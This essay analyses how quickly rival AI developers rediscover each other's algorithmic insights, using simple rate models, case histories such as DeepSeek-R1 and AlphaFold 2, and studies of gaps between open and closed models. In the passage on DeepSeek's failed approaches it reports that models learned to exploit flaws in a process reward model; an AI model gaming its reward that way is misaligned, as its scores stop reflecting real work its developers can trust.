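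The formula h = nq assumes that rivals search independently. Suppose each of four rivals has a 50% chance of working on the right problem, and a rival working on it finds the answer at a rate of 1 a year. The average total rate is 2 a year whether or not they choose their problems independently. If they do, there is only a 6% chance that nobody is working on the right one. If all four read the same papers and follow the same hunches, they either all work on it or all ignore it, so the chance that nobody is working on it is 50%. Adding a fifth rival who thinks the same way wouldn't lower that chance.

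Herr and colleagues note that people who search for software flaws differ in what they look for. An intelligence agency may have the skill to combine several minor flaws into a working attack, while a weaker group has to wait for a flaw it can use immediately. AI companies have more similar aims and staff, so their choices are probably more closely correlated, and if one company overlooks an insight, its rivals are more likely to overlook it too.

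A constant rate also means that a rival who has worked on a problem for years is no closer to solving it than one who has just started. Doraszelski's model instead lets the rate rise as a firm accumulates knowledge. Suppose that h starts at zero and rises steadily, with the average time to rediscovery still six months. The chance that the secret lasts three months is then 82%, compared with 61% under a constant rate, but the chance that it lasts a year is 4% rather than 14%. If rivals were already well into their search when the leader made its discovery, the early period of safety would be shorter.

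Rivals may also give up. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2016) models two firms working on a problem that may have no solution. The longer a firm fails, the less likely it thinks a solution is, and eventually it quits to save money. A firm that finds the answer shortly before that point does best to keep quiet and hope the other firm quits.

The same reasoning applies to a single rival. Suppose it starts 50% confident that an idea can work, and would succeed at a rate of 1 a year if the idea did work. After two years of failure, its confidence should be down to 12%. If it then stops searching, its contribution to h falls to zero, even if the idea is sound.

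An existence signal does the opposite. If the leader releases a product that plainly depends on the idea, the rival's confidence goes from 12% to nearly 100%, and it has good reason to put more people on the problem. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* calls this a "four minute mile" effect. The leader therefore can't assume h will stay the same after a launch.

### Leaks and substitutes

A secret can also lose its value through spillover or because a better method makes it unnecessary. If these events happen at a combined constant rate x, the secret stays exclusive and useful for 1/(h + x) years on average.

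Suppose that x is 1 a year. The lead from an easy insight in the mixture, with h = 2.6, would last a little over three months instead of just under five. The lead from a hard one, with h = 0.2, would last 10 months instead of five years. So good security adds little to the lead from an easy insight, because rivals will soon find it anyway, but it can make the lead from a hard one last several times as long.

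But security can't stop better methods from replacing old ones. If x consists entirely of substitutes, the leader in the mixed example holds about five useful exclusive insights instead of 18.5. Its long tail of durable secrets gives it only slightly more than the four it would hold if every insight had a rate of 2. Researchers told Ablon and Bogart that most of their software exploits stopped working because programmers changed the code, and that rediscovery was a less common cause. The lead a developer gets from old secrets therefore depends on whether they still matter, as well as on whether anyone else knows them. Insights that later ones build on should stay useful for longer.

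### Insights of unequal value

Counting insights can be misleading if a few are worth far more than the rest. Suppose the leader in the earlier example, which finds 12 a year with h = 2, gets half of its yearly progress from one insight and the other half from the remaining 11. On average, it holds 5.5 small exclusive insights and half a big one.

If big insights turn up at random, about once a year, the leader has no big exclusive insight 61% of the time. Its secrets are then equivalent to having about 1.3 times the computing power. When it has one, they are equivalent to about 2.3 times. A rival that found the right insight could therefore greatly reduce the leader's advantage in a single day, even though the leader would have lost only one exclusive insight.

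Rivals may also rediscover big insights sooner, because more people look for them. If rivals rediscovered each one at a rate of 4 a year instead of 2, the leader would keep it to itself for three months on average, and 78% of the time the leader would have no big insight that rivals lacked.

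## How quickly have rival AI teams reached the same algorithmic insights?

In the last section's model, the length of a lead depends on the rediscovery rate, and the history of AI is the most direct evidence of what that rate might be. Only a few cases have reliable dates, and in several of them the later team knew something about the earlier team's work. The lags in these cases range from a few weeks to 15 years.

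### Backpropagation

A neural network is a calculation with a very large number of adjustable weights. Training it requires working out how a small change in each weight would affect the error in the network's output. Backpropagation does this by starting from the error and working backwards one layer at a time, using the results for each layer to calculate those for the layer before. For a network with a million weights, this takes a few times as much computation as running the network once, whereas changing one weight at a time and rerunning the network would take a million runs. Developers train nearly all modern neural networks with backpropagation.

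Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, described the general method behind backpropagation in his master's thesis in 1970. He was studying how rounding errors build up in long calculations and didn't apply the method to neural networks. Paul Werbos reached it in his Harvard doctoral thesis in 1974. David Parker at Stanford and the psychologist David Rumelhart in San Diego each arrived at it in 1982, and Yann LeCun, a doctoral student in Paris, published a version in 1985. The method became famous only in 1986, when Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams described it in *Nature*.

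The lag was four years for Werbos, 12 for Parker and Rumelhart, and 15 for LeCun. They seem to have worked without knowing of each other's results, but they shared a public background. The underlying calculus was centuries old, and control engineers had used a related method to plan flight paths since the early 1960s.

Nobody kept backpropagation secret, so the long lags reflect a lack of interest. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book that persuaded many researchers that neural networks were a dead end, and computers were then too slow for anyone to prove them wrong. When interest revived in the early 1980s, several people found the method within a few years, much as three botanists published Mendel's ratios in 1900. Far more people work on AI now, so these lags are a poor guide to how long a current secret would last.

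### AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Every two years, research groups compete to predict protein shapes that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. In the 2020 contest, Google's AI company DeepMind won by a wide margin with a neural network called AlphaFold 2. The organisers announced the results on 30 November 2020, but DeepMind didn't publish the full method until 15 July 2021.

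The same day, David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington published RoseTTAFold, a network that worked in a similar way. According to Epoch AI, the laboratory knew from DeepMind that AlphaFold 2 went directly from a set of related protein sequences to a finished shape. It also knew that AlphaFold 2 used attention, a way for a network to weigh every part of its input against every other part, and had a component designed to handle rotations of the protein. It didn't know the detailed design, the measure of error DeepMind used in training, or DeepMind's training tricks.

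The RoseTTAFold team knew that AlphaFold 2's accuracy was achievable and had some information about its method, but still did not match that accuracy. Epoch AI estimates from a published chart that average accuracy was 80.3% for RoseTTAFold and 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. It also estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much computing power, but doesn't think that explains the gap, because AlphaFold 2 was probably the more efficient design. If so, much of the difference came from details that DeepMind had not yet disclosed.

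Epoch AI calls Baker's group a small team of academics, which is true but understates its expertise. It was one of the world's leading protein design groups and had come second to DeepMind in the contest, and few other groups could have moved as fast. It also already had the data, because the Protein Data Bank is public.

The seven months are also counted from the announcement, but DeepMind had a working system by the summer of 2020, when it made its predictions. Counted from then, the lag was about a year, and the rival version was still weaker. Matching AlphaFold 2 took longer. In June 2022, a group led by Mohammed AlQuraishi at Columbia University released a network that it had trained from scratch to the same accuracy. The group had DeepMind's full paper and some of its code.

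### Reasoning models

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely available reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. The company said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to teach o1 to work through problems at length in text. It published charts in which o1's scores on a mathematics exam rose with the amount of this training and with the time the model spent on each problem. OpenAI showed a few complete examples of o1's reasoning but hid the reasoning from ordinary users, partly to protect its competitive position. It didn't disclose how it rewarded the model, what problems it trained the model on or how big the model was.

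Rivals therefore knew that a model like o1 was possible and had a rough outline of how to build one. Some of the other public clues were misleading. In 2023, OpenAI published research on process reward models, which grade each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Many outsiders guessed that o1 combined one of these with tree search, which DeepMind's Go programs used to explore many branches before choosing one.

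The Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of its reasoning model on 20 November 2024, ten weeks after the o1 preview. It released the finished model, R1, on 20 January 2025, and another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, announced Kimi k1.5 the same day, a little over four months after the o1 preview.

#### What DeepSeek and Moonshot found

The method that Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe is simple. They took a large language model that DeepSeek had already trained to predict text, and gave it problems with answers that a computer could check, such as maths questions and programming tasks. The model attempted each problem 16 times. Apart from a reward for laying out the answer properly, an attempt scored 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. Training then made the model more likely to produce attempts that beat the average of their group, using the formula

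advantage of an attempt = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

Guo and colleagues ran this for 10,400 rounds of 32 problems, or about 5.3 million attempts. The model's score on AIME, a difficult maths exam for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. They hadn't given it any examples of long reasoning to imitate, but its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. After more training to make its answers more readable and the model useful for other tasks, R1 scored 79.8% on the exam and o1 scored 79.2%. R1 was also close to o1 in programming contests, but behind on graduate-level science questions (71.5% against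 75.7%) and well behind on a test of factual knowledge (30% against 47%).

The model learns nothing from this method if all 16 attempts at a problem fail, because none of them beats the average. A model that solves a problem 16% of the time has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts, but that chance falls to 15% if it solves the problem only 1% of the time. So the method needs a fairly good model to start with, which may be why nobody made it work well with the much weaker models of a few years earlier.

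DeepSeek's first attempts failed. Guo and colleagues tried the method on models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights, and neither made meaningful progress on AIME. As their answers got longer, the models tended to repeat themselves. The method worked once the team moved to models with 32 billion weights or more. OpenAI's success with o1 would have been a good reason to carry on, but Guo and colleagues don't date the failures, so we can't be sure it is why DeepSeek continued.

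Guo and colleagues also tried both approaches that outsiders had suspected OpenAI of using, process reward models and tree search. They found it hard to define a single step of reasoning or judge whether one was correct, and models learned to exploit flaws in the process reward model. Tree search ran into trouble because a piece of text can continue in vastly more ways than a board game has moves, and because it needs a second model to judge unfinished answers, which was hard to train. They add that their failures don't prove that either approach is useless.

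Moonshot arrived at much the same method. In *Kimi k1.5*, Du, Gao and colleagues (2025) also did without tree search and process reward models, and they report matching o1. They cite OpenAI's work on training models to reason with reinforcement learning, so they too knew it could be done. That two companies ended up with the same simple method is some evidence that it was easy to find once people knew roughly where to look. The evidence would be stronger if we knew the companies hadn't been in touch, but both hire from the same few Beijing universities, and the papers can't rule out informal contact.

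Neither paper shows that OpenAI used the same method, because OpenAI has never published its own. But Mark Chen, who led research there, wrote in January 2025 that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. Even if the methods differed, the results were equivalent, which is what matters to a developer with a secret.

#### What it cost

DeepSeek's reinforcement learning used 512 chips for a total of under 12 days. Guo and colleagues put the cost at $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip per hour. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, DeepSeek reported a cost of $5.6 million for the final training run of the underlying language model, so the reinforcement learning cost about 5% as much.

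Neither figure includes failed experiments or salaries, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who think DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware. The insight was cheap to apply for a company that already had a strong language model, many chips and people who understood reinforcement learning. DeepSeek had all of these before o1 came out, except the final version of the language model. It had published the training formula above in a February 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning.

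The low cost also means that a rival could use the insight quickly. A company can add reasoning to a model it already has, and DeepSeek's runs to do this took less than two weeks. Epoch AI points out that a company that learns how a rival's model works may still need about three months for a new training run, but that applies to insights about training a language model from scratch.

#### When did the clock start?

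The four-month gap is between two public releases, and the real rediscovery lag could be longer or shorter. OpenAI had the insight before September 2024. Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI researchers were excited about a project called Q\*, which could solve school-level maths problems, and in July 2024 that the project had been renamed Strawberry, which later became o1. If Q\* already contained the main idea, OpenAI had it for about a year before DeepSeek's preview, though the press reports during that year gave a weak signal that such a method existed.

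Rivals may have made the discovery months before they released anything. Epoch AI has heard that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1, but Anthropic didn't release a reasoning model until February 2025. The claim is hearsay, but DeepSeek's short training runs make it fairly plausible for a company that was already close to the discovery.

OpenAI kept the method secret for a year, but the secret seems to have lasted only two weeks to four months once the product was public. This is a large effect, and it is what one would expect if knowing that a method exists helps rivals find it. But this is only one case, and rivals were already working on related ideas, so some of them might have found the method at about the same time if OpenAI had said nothing.

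#### Did DeepSeek train on OpenAI's models?

A company can also catch up by training its model on the output of a rival's. Such spillover would weaken the case for rediscovery. In January 2025 OpenAI told reporters it had some evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models.

Guo and colleagues say they trained the underlying language model only on ordinary web pages and e-books. They say some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but that they didn't include these deliberately. The answers probably came from OpenAI's older models, because the training text stops in July 2024, two months before o1 came out. They could have made DeepSeek's model better at maths, but they couldn't have shown it how o1 reasons.

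As a control, DeepSeek also applied the same reinforcement learning to a maths model with 7 billion weights that another Chinese company, Alibaba, had released in August 2024. That was before o1 came out, so the model could not have been trained on o1's output. After the reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME and 18.1% on the 2025 exam, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for the version that Alibaba had trained to follow instructions. These scores are far below R1's, but they show that the method works without o1's help. They also suggest that a small model can benefit if it is already good at maths, although DeepSeek's own small models did not.

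Guo and colleagues do not make clear whether they only chose a model from before o1 or also ran the training before o1 came out. If they ran it before, DeepSeek found the main idea without o1 to show that it could work, and lagged OpenAI by less than the release dates suggest.

OpenAI's decision to hide o1's reasoning made copying harder. Other teams prompted o1 with hard problems and trained on its long answers, but they didn't have its raw reasoning. When Guo and colleagues trained a 32-billion-weight model on R1's full reasoning, it scored 72.6% on AIME. A model of the same size and family that they trained with reinforcement learning alone scored 47.0%. Copying a strong model's reasoning worked much better than rediscovering how to reason, at least at that size.

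Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's success partly to "distillation from reasoning models" (training on their output) and cite the R1 paper. But the distillation in that paper runs from R1 to smaller models, so it isn't evidence that DeepSeek copied o1. On balance, DeepSeek seems to have rediscovered the method, knowing from o1 that such a model was possible and starting from a language model that had absorbed some of OpenAI's earlier work.

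Later cases will be harder to judge. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic has since accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the output of its Claude models. It also describes attempts to trace a model's origins from the words and phrases it overuses, which suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's output to training on Google's. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this evidence, partly because people have used similar arguments to suggest that Anthropic's models learned from DeepSeek's.

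### Papers published days or weeks apart

AI researchers often publish the same idea at almost the same time. For example, on 16 February 2025 DeepSeek published Native Sparse Attention, a method for processing long documents with less computation, and two days later Moonshot published a similar method called Mixture of Block Attention. Standard attention compares each word with every earlier word, so a document ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. In both new methods, the model divides the earlier text into blocks, estimates which blocks matter for the current word and examines only those closely.

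DeepSeek's model also keeps a compressed summary of the other blocks and always uses the most recent words. DeepSeek trained it this way from the start, while Moonshot's version can be added to an existing model. But the two designs solve the same problem in much the same way, and a company with one would have little need for the other.

We can learn almost nothing about the rediscovery lag from the two days between the papers. Moonshot researcher Enzhe Lu wrote that the company's project had begun in May 2023 and gone through several failed versions. If DeepSeek started later, it may have found the idea more than a year after Moonshot first had it. Both companies also drew on several years of published research on sparse attention.

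In 2022, image generators turned random noise into a picture in many small steps. Between 7 September and 6 October that year, teams at the University of Texas, New York University and Meta each published a way to train a network to follow a much more direct path from noise to picture. They called their methods rectified flow, stochastic interpolants and flow matching, respectively, but the mathematics is nearly the same. All three teams built on a 2020 result that described image generation as a smooth flow, so this is a clear case of rivals working from the same public research. Within about two years, leading image generators were using the method.

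Speculative decoding, which makes language models write faster, is a less certain case of independent discovery. A small model drafts the next few words and a large one checks them all at once instead of writing them one at a time. Google researchers published the method in November 2022, and DeepMind researchers published it about two months later. The companies had the same owner, so it is hard to rule out contact between the teams.

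In September 2025 Alibaba released a language model in which about three quarters of the layers used a substitute for attention that needs less computation. Seven weeks later Moonshot released a model that also used a substitute in about three quarters of its layers. Both companies had adapted a method that researchers at MIT and Nvidia published in December 2024. Moonshot probably didn't have time to work out its design after seeing Alibaba's, but it did have time to adjust its own.

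These examples are easy to find because the teams published their work. As with the famous multiple discoveries in science, publication also makes the gaps between discoveries shorter than they would be if the ideas were kept secret.

### Insights that took years

Some insights went unnoticed even though many companies could afford to find them. A developer with a training budget has to choose between a bigger model and more text. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published scaling laws that recommended spending most of any increase on a bigger model. In March 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the Chinchilla result, which corrected this. They found that the model and the amount of text should grow at the same rate. If the computing power rises a hundredfold, the two rules give different answers:

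| Rule | Model grows | Training text grows |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 scaling laws | 29 times | 3.5 times |
| 2022 correction | 10 times | 10 times |

DeepMind tested the correction by training a model with 70 billion weights on 1.4 trillion word fragments. The model outperformed the company's earlier one, which had taken about the same computing power to train but had four times as many weights and was trained on less than a quarter as much text.

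In the 26 months between the two papers, several companies trained very large models on too little text. In 2021, Microsoft and Nvidia built a model with 530 billion weights and trained it on only 270 billion word fragments, about half a fragment per weight. Chinchilla was trained on 20 fragments per weight. The companies had the data and computing power to discover the mistake, but they had little reason to look because an answer had already been published. A wrong published answer can apparently delay a discovery, much as the Manhattan Project's assumption about slow neutrons did.

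The delay may have been even shorter than 26 months, since Shlegeris reports that people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew the corrected result. We don't know when they found it.

Chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a language model to write out its reasoning before it answers, is the clearest case of a method that took almost no resources to try. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside users in June 2020. Within weeks, players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure built on GPT-3, reported that the model did arithmetic better if they asked a character to explain each step. Google researchers published a version of the idea in November 2021 and a better-known one in January 2022, about a year and a half after the players' reports.

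In May 2022 a team from the University of Tokyo and Google showed that adding "Let's think step by step" to a question raised a newer OpenAI model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%. The original GPT-3 would have gained less, since the method works better on stronger models, but anybody with access could have tested it in an afternoon. The fantasy game players' posts were public, though academic researchers probably weren't reading their forums.

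The value of other insights is hard to see until models become large. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) distinguishes improvements that help at any size from those that help only with a lot of computing power. Multi-query attention, which a Google researcher published in 2019, is of the second kind. A model writing text has to store notes on every earlier word, and a standard model keeps a separate set for each of its attention heads, the dozens of parallel units that compare words. With multi-query attention, all the heads share one set, so a model with 32 heads needs a thirty-second of the memory for these notes. Researchers in 2019 tested it on small models that had memory to spare, and its value became clear only as models grew. Google used it in a very large model in 2022.

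Josephson and his colleagues tested several improvements on a small model with 165 million weights. Three that help models of any size together cut the computing power needed by a factor of about 3.5. Josephson estimates that the transformer design cuts it by a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale but much less on small models. If the most valuable insights can be seen only at large scale, universities and small companies can't find them, and a leading developer has only a handful of rivals to worry about.

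Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how fast AI might advance, disagrees. He argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few teams can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, which is enough to reveal many of these effects. If that is right, a rival needs a lot of compute for experiments, but not as much as the leader.

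The evidence on both sides is thin. Josephson's team tested only one size of model, sorted the improvements partly by reading the literature, and left out methods applied after the main training run, such as the reinforcement learning behind R1. That method seemed to need a large model, because it had failed on DeepSeek's small ones. But days after R1 came out, Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, used the same approach to teach a 3-billion-weight model to solve a number puzzle for under $30. So the experiment could be done cheaply by someone who knew which puzzle and which model to try.

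### The cases compared

| Insight | First found | Found again | Lag | What the later team knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Linnainmaa, 1970 | Werbos, 1974; Parker and Rumelhart, 1982; LeCun, 1985 | 4 to 15 years | Shared public background |
| AlphaFold 2 | DeepMind, by summer 2020 | Baker's laboratory, mid-2021, less accurate | About 1 year; 7 months from the announcement | That it worked, and its outline |
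| Reasoning models | OpenAI, perhaps by late 2023 | DeepSeek, by November 2024; Moonshot, by January 2025 | Perhaps 1 year; 10 weeks from the announcement | That it worked, and its outline |
| Sparse attention in blocks | Moonshot, from 2023 | DeepSeek, by February 2025 | Unknown; papers 2 days apart | Shared public background |
| Flow matching | Texas, September 2022 | New York and Meta, within a month | Unknown; papers 1 month apart | Shared public background |
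| Speculative decoding | Google, by November 2022 | DeepMind, by February 2023 | Unknown; papers 2 months apart | Unclear; same parent company |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Game players, mid-2020 | Google, November 2021 | About 16 months | Probably nothing |
| Corrected scaling laws | Unknown | DeepMind, by March 2022 | Unknown; 26 months after the mistaken version | A wrong answer |

Like the earlier table of historical secrets, this one can't include insights that nobody has rediscovered or disclosed. The mixture of easy and hard insights in the previous section illustrates how much this omission could shorten the average lag. The average insight in that mixture stays exclusive for about 18 months. But if a historian looked at each insight a year after its discovery and listed only those that rivals had found, about 94% of the list would be easy insights, and the average lag would be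 under four months.

The table also leaves out almost all small improvements. Josephson quotes Amodei as writing that every frontier company regularly finds ways to save computing power, often by a factor of about 1.2, sometimes 2 and occasionally 10. Outsiders have no name for most of these and wouldn't notice if two companies had the same one. Leaving them out could bias the average lag in either direction, because a rival that finds the same improvement usually keeps it secret too.

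## What do the gaps between AI developers say about secret insights?

Case histories leave out insights that rivals haven't found yet, but those insights should still affect how good each developer's models are. If a developer has valuable secrets, its models should be better than its computing power alone would predict, and its rivals' models should trail for a while. Researchers have measured both effects, but several other things could also cause them.

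### Does it matter who built the model?

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They collected or estimated the computing power that went into training each one, and its score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. They then split each score into parts that depend on the training compute, the release date, the company that built the model, and whatever is left over:

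ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

y is the score, adjusted for lucky guesses. The left-hand side is its log-odds, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where gains are harder to make. The period effect is the same for every model released at about the same time, so it captures progress shared by the whole field. The developer effect is a fixed amount added for each company, and the model effect is the remainder.

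They estimated β at 0.79, so ten times the compute would take a model from 50% to about 69%. The same number turns a developer effect into an equivalent amount of compute:

compute multiplier = 10^(developer effect / β)

Microsoft's developer effect was 1.41, which means its models did as well as if it had trained them with about 60 times as much compute as a typical small developer. DeepSeek's compute multiplier was 2.3.

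Across all 809 models, training compute accounted for 32% of the differences in score. Mertens and colleagues estimated that the developer accounted for 14% to 18%, though the share was as high as 34% in narrower samples of major developers. Nearly half of the variation remained as differences between individual models.

Compute mattered much more at the frontier. The best model in the first year of the data, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30%. The best in the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 85% after training with about 5,000 times as much compute. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of frontier performance to compute. Between these two models the log-odds rose by 2.5. Extra compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3, while the model effect subtracted 1.3 because GPT-4.5 got less out of its compute than OpenAI's other models. The change of developer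 was worth as much as a little over twice the compute, compared with the actual increase of about 5,000 times.

### Why a developer effect isn't a secret

Mertens and colleagues use "secret sauce" for anything that consistently lets a company get more from its compute, including good datasets, larger models to learn from and better engineering. A company can have all of these without knowing anything its rivals don't.

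Microsoft and Nvidia had the largest effects, with multipliers of about 60. Both specialised in small models that learned from larger ones. Microsoft trained its Phi models partly on text written by larger models, and Nvidia made its Minitron models by trimming a large model and training the smaller version to imitate it. The formula doesn't count the compute used for the larger models, so the small ones look extraordinarily efficient. Both companies published their methods.

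For the companies most likely to have valuable secrets, the estimates are almost useless. OpenAI's multiplier is about 10, but the margin of error runs from about 0.2 to more than 500. The effects for Anthropic and xAI are equally uncertain. None of the three discloses how much compute it uses, so Mertens and colleagues relied on an outsider's guesses. The overall results were similar without those guesses, but leaving them out meant dropping most of these companies' models.

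The formula can also miss real secrets. It gives each company one fixed bonus for two and a half years, so an insight that a company had to itself for six months would show up mainly as a model effect. If rivals then found it too, it would look like shared progress. If the companies with the best secrets also buy the most compute, the formula may attribute some of the secrets' effect to compute. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models because they had no data on the compute such models use while answering, so the main results exclude the best-documented recent secret.

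Perhaps the most useful finding is that models from the same company differ widely in efficiency. After allowing for compute, release date and developer, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. On a maths test the ratio was 186. A company's teams can presumably use most of the same secrets, so the gaps probably come from the models' different purposes, training runs that went badly and errors in the data. So if a rival's model is a fifth as efficient as the leader's, that is weak evidence that the rival is missing an insight.

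### How far behind are the followers?

Measuring how long followers take to match the leader's results doesn't require knowing how much compute anyone used. Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and uses it to compare closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download. Its page *Open-weight models* lists a series of estimates of the lag. Epoch AI's comparison of Chinese and US models gives similar results because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading US ones are closed.

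Governments have made their own estimates of these gaps. The UK's AI Security Institute tested models on hacking tasks for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4, as Digital Watch reported in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

| Estimate | Who is behind | Time | Gap |
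|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | Open models | 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability | Chinese models | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI, general ability | DeepSeek V4 | April 2026 | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability | Open models | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, hacking | Open models | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly from photos | Open models | September 2026 | 7 months |
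| Epoch AI, hacking | Open models | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Some of the spread comes from the method. For the four-month figure, Epoch AI took the best open model on each day and looked for the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better, so near ties counted as catching up. Requiring the open model to score strictly higher increased the gap to six months. The average gap was 8 points, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which would make the gap nearly seven months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5's score in April 2026, a little over eight months after OpenAI released GPT-5.

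The measured gap depends at least as much on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train towards a public test, and Epoch AI suspects that open developers do so more. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 took first place in a ranking of website coding but scored only about 39% on Epoch AI's hardest maths problems, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. In the same month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* rated it significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models.

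### Why the gap could stay steady

These estimates mostly fall between three and eight months, and Epoch AI describes the lag of open models as roughly constant. Test scores show when a rival caught up but not how, because the scores would be the same whether rivals rediscovered the leader's insights in about half a year or learned them in that time through papers, new hires or rumour.

Less compute could produce a steady gap even if there were no secrets at all. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, on top of the threefold yearly gain from better algorithms. Together they make effective compute grow about fifteenfold a year. A rival that had all the leader's insights but only a tenth of its compute would then be behind by

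log(10) / log(15) = 0.85 years, or about 10 months

A tenfold difference in training compute is realistic. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with roughly a tenth of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-5, though its figure for GPT-5 is speculative. This rough calculation suggests that followers are doing better than their compute would predict, and that missing insights explain none of the gaps.

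A rival could be only four months behind and still lack many of the leader's insights, because followers get help from the leaders' models. Epoch AI weakly guesses that training on a stronger model's output can cut the compute a rival needs several-fold. Buck Shlegeris thinks AI companies have few secret insights, partly because open models aren't far behind. But he adds that this gap understates how far behind the open models' algorithms are, since developers probably trained those models on closed models' output.

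MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, according to Epoch AI. This is some evidence that followers do a lot of their own research, since they wouldn't need so many experiments if finished methods leaked to them. But a company that has only heard the outline of a method also needs experiments to make it work, so the compute figures don't show how much of the followers' progress is rediscovery.

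A leader that kept its best model private would provide a better test. Its rivals should fall further behind if they learn mainly from released products, but the secrecy should make little difference if they mainly rediscover ideas themselves. However, outsiders can't measure the gap to a model they can't test. Epoch AI gives unreleased models as one reason its own estimates may be too low.

### What inside information is worth

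Shlegeris asks how much people inside a company know that outsiders don't. In May 2026 he compared two ways of learning more, which were taking a job at a frontier AI company and owning a crystal ball that showed him everything he would otherwise learn over the next n months, including rumours. He guessed that he would be indifferent between them if n were about 2.5. Company staff he asked gave a similar median answer.

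He reached the number by considering what insiders know about safety work, new models' capabilities, and algorithms. He thinks algorithms have mattered least, and that companies now have fewer big secrets than they did. One of the exceptions he lists is a negative result. He believes OpenAI's staff knew well before outsiders that scaling up one kind of reinforcement learning for AI agents would not be enough for massive gains. Knowing that an approach disappoints can save a developer a lot of compute, and rivals would have to run the failed experiments themselves to find out.

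The 2.5-month figure is one person's guess, based on what would help him make AI safer. A competitor would probably care much more about algorithms. He also hears a good deal from friends at AI companies, so an ordinary outsider would presumably gain more from the job.

The guess suggests that a typical secret lasts longer than 2.5 months, because an employee learns one company's secrets, whereas the crystal ball shows news from all of them. Suppose that four companies produce useful private information at the same rate, and that each piece takes L months to get out. The job gives Shlegeris L months' worth of one company's information. The crystal ball gives him 2.5 months' worth from each of the four, or 10 months' worth in all, so the two are equal when L is 10. That figure is very rough, since employees also hear gossip about rivals and don't see everything at their own company. By Shlegeris's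 count, OpenAI kept its first reasoning model secret for about 10 months.

He also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew how to train reasoning models. If that is true, OpenAI had an exclusive insight for much of that time without realising it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define more precisely how long a secret is worth having, which they call its shelf life. An insight's shelf life ends when a better method replaces it or somebody else discovers it independently. Leaks don't end it, whereas Shlegeris's guess does include rumours and product launches. Nobody has measured shelf life directly.

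An insight's shelf life affects whether it is worth stealing, as well as whether it is worth guarding. If a method for training models from scratch has a shelf life of two months, a thief who needs three months for a training run gets almost nothing from it.

### Insights that only pay off at large scale

The developers compared so far had much the same chance of finding an insight. Their chances may differ for insights that need a lot of compute to show their value. Josephson's team had raised this possibility, and Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested it more directly in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small language models, both transformers and the older long short-term memory networks, at a range of sizes and compared how much compute each design needed to reach the same accuracy.

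The transformer's advantage over the older design grew with scale. With the refinements made since 2017, it needed about an eighth of the older design's compute to reach an easy target, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. But the refinements themselves gave about the same saving at every size tested.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended these trends to the much larger training runs of 2023, and estimated that better algorithms had cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3,360 since 2012. The transformer accounted for a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla correction for 3.7. Together they made up 88% of the total gain, measured in logarithms because the factors multiply. All the other improvements they counted had a combined factor of only 2.6.

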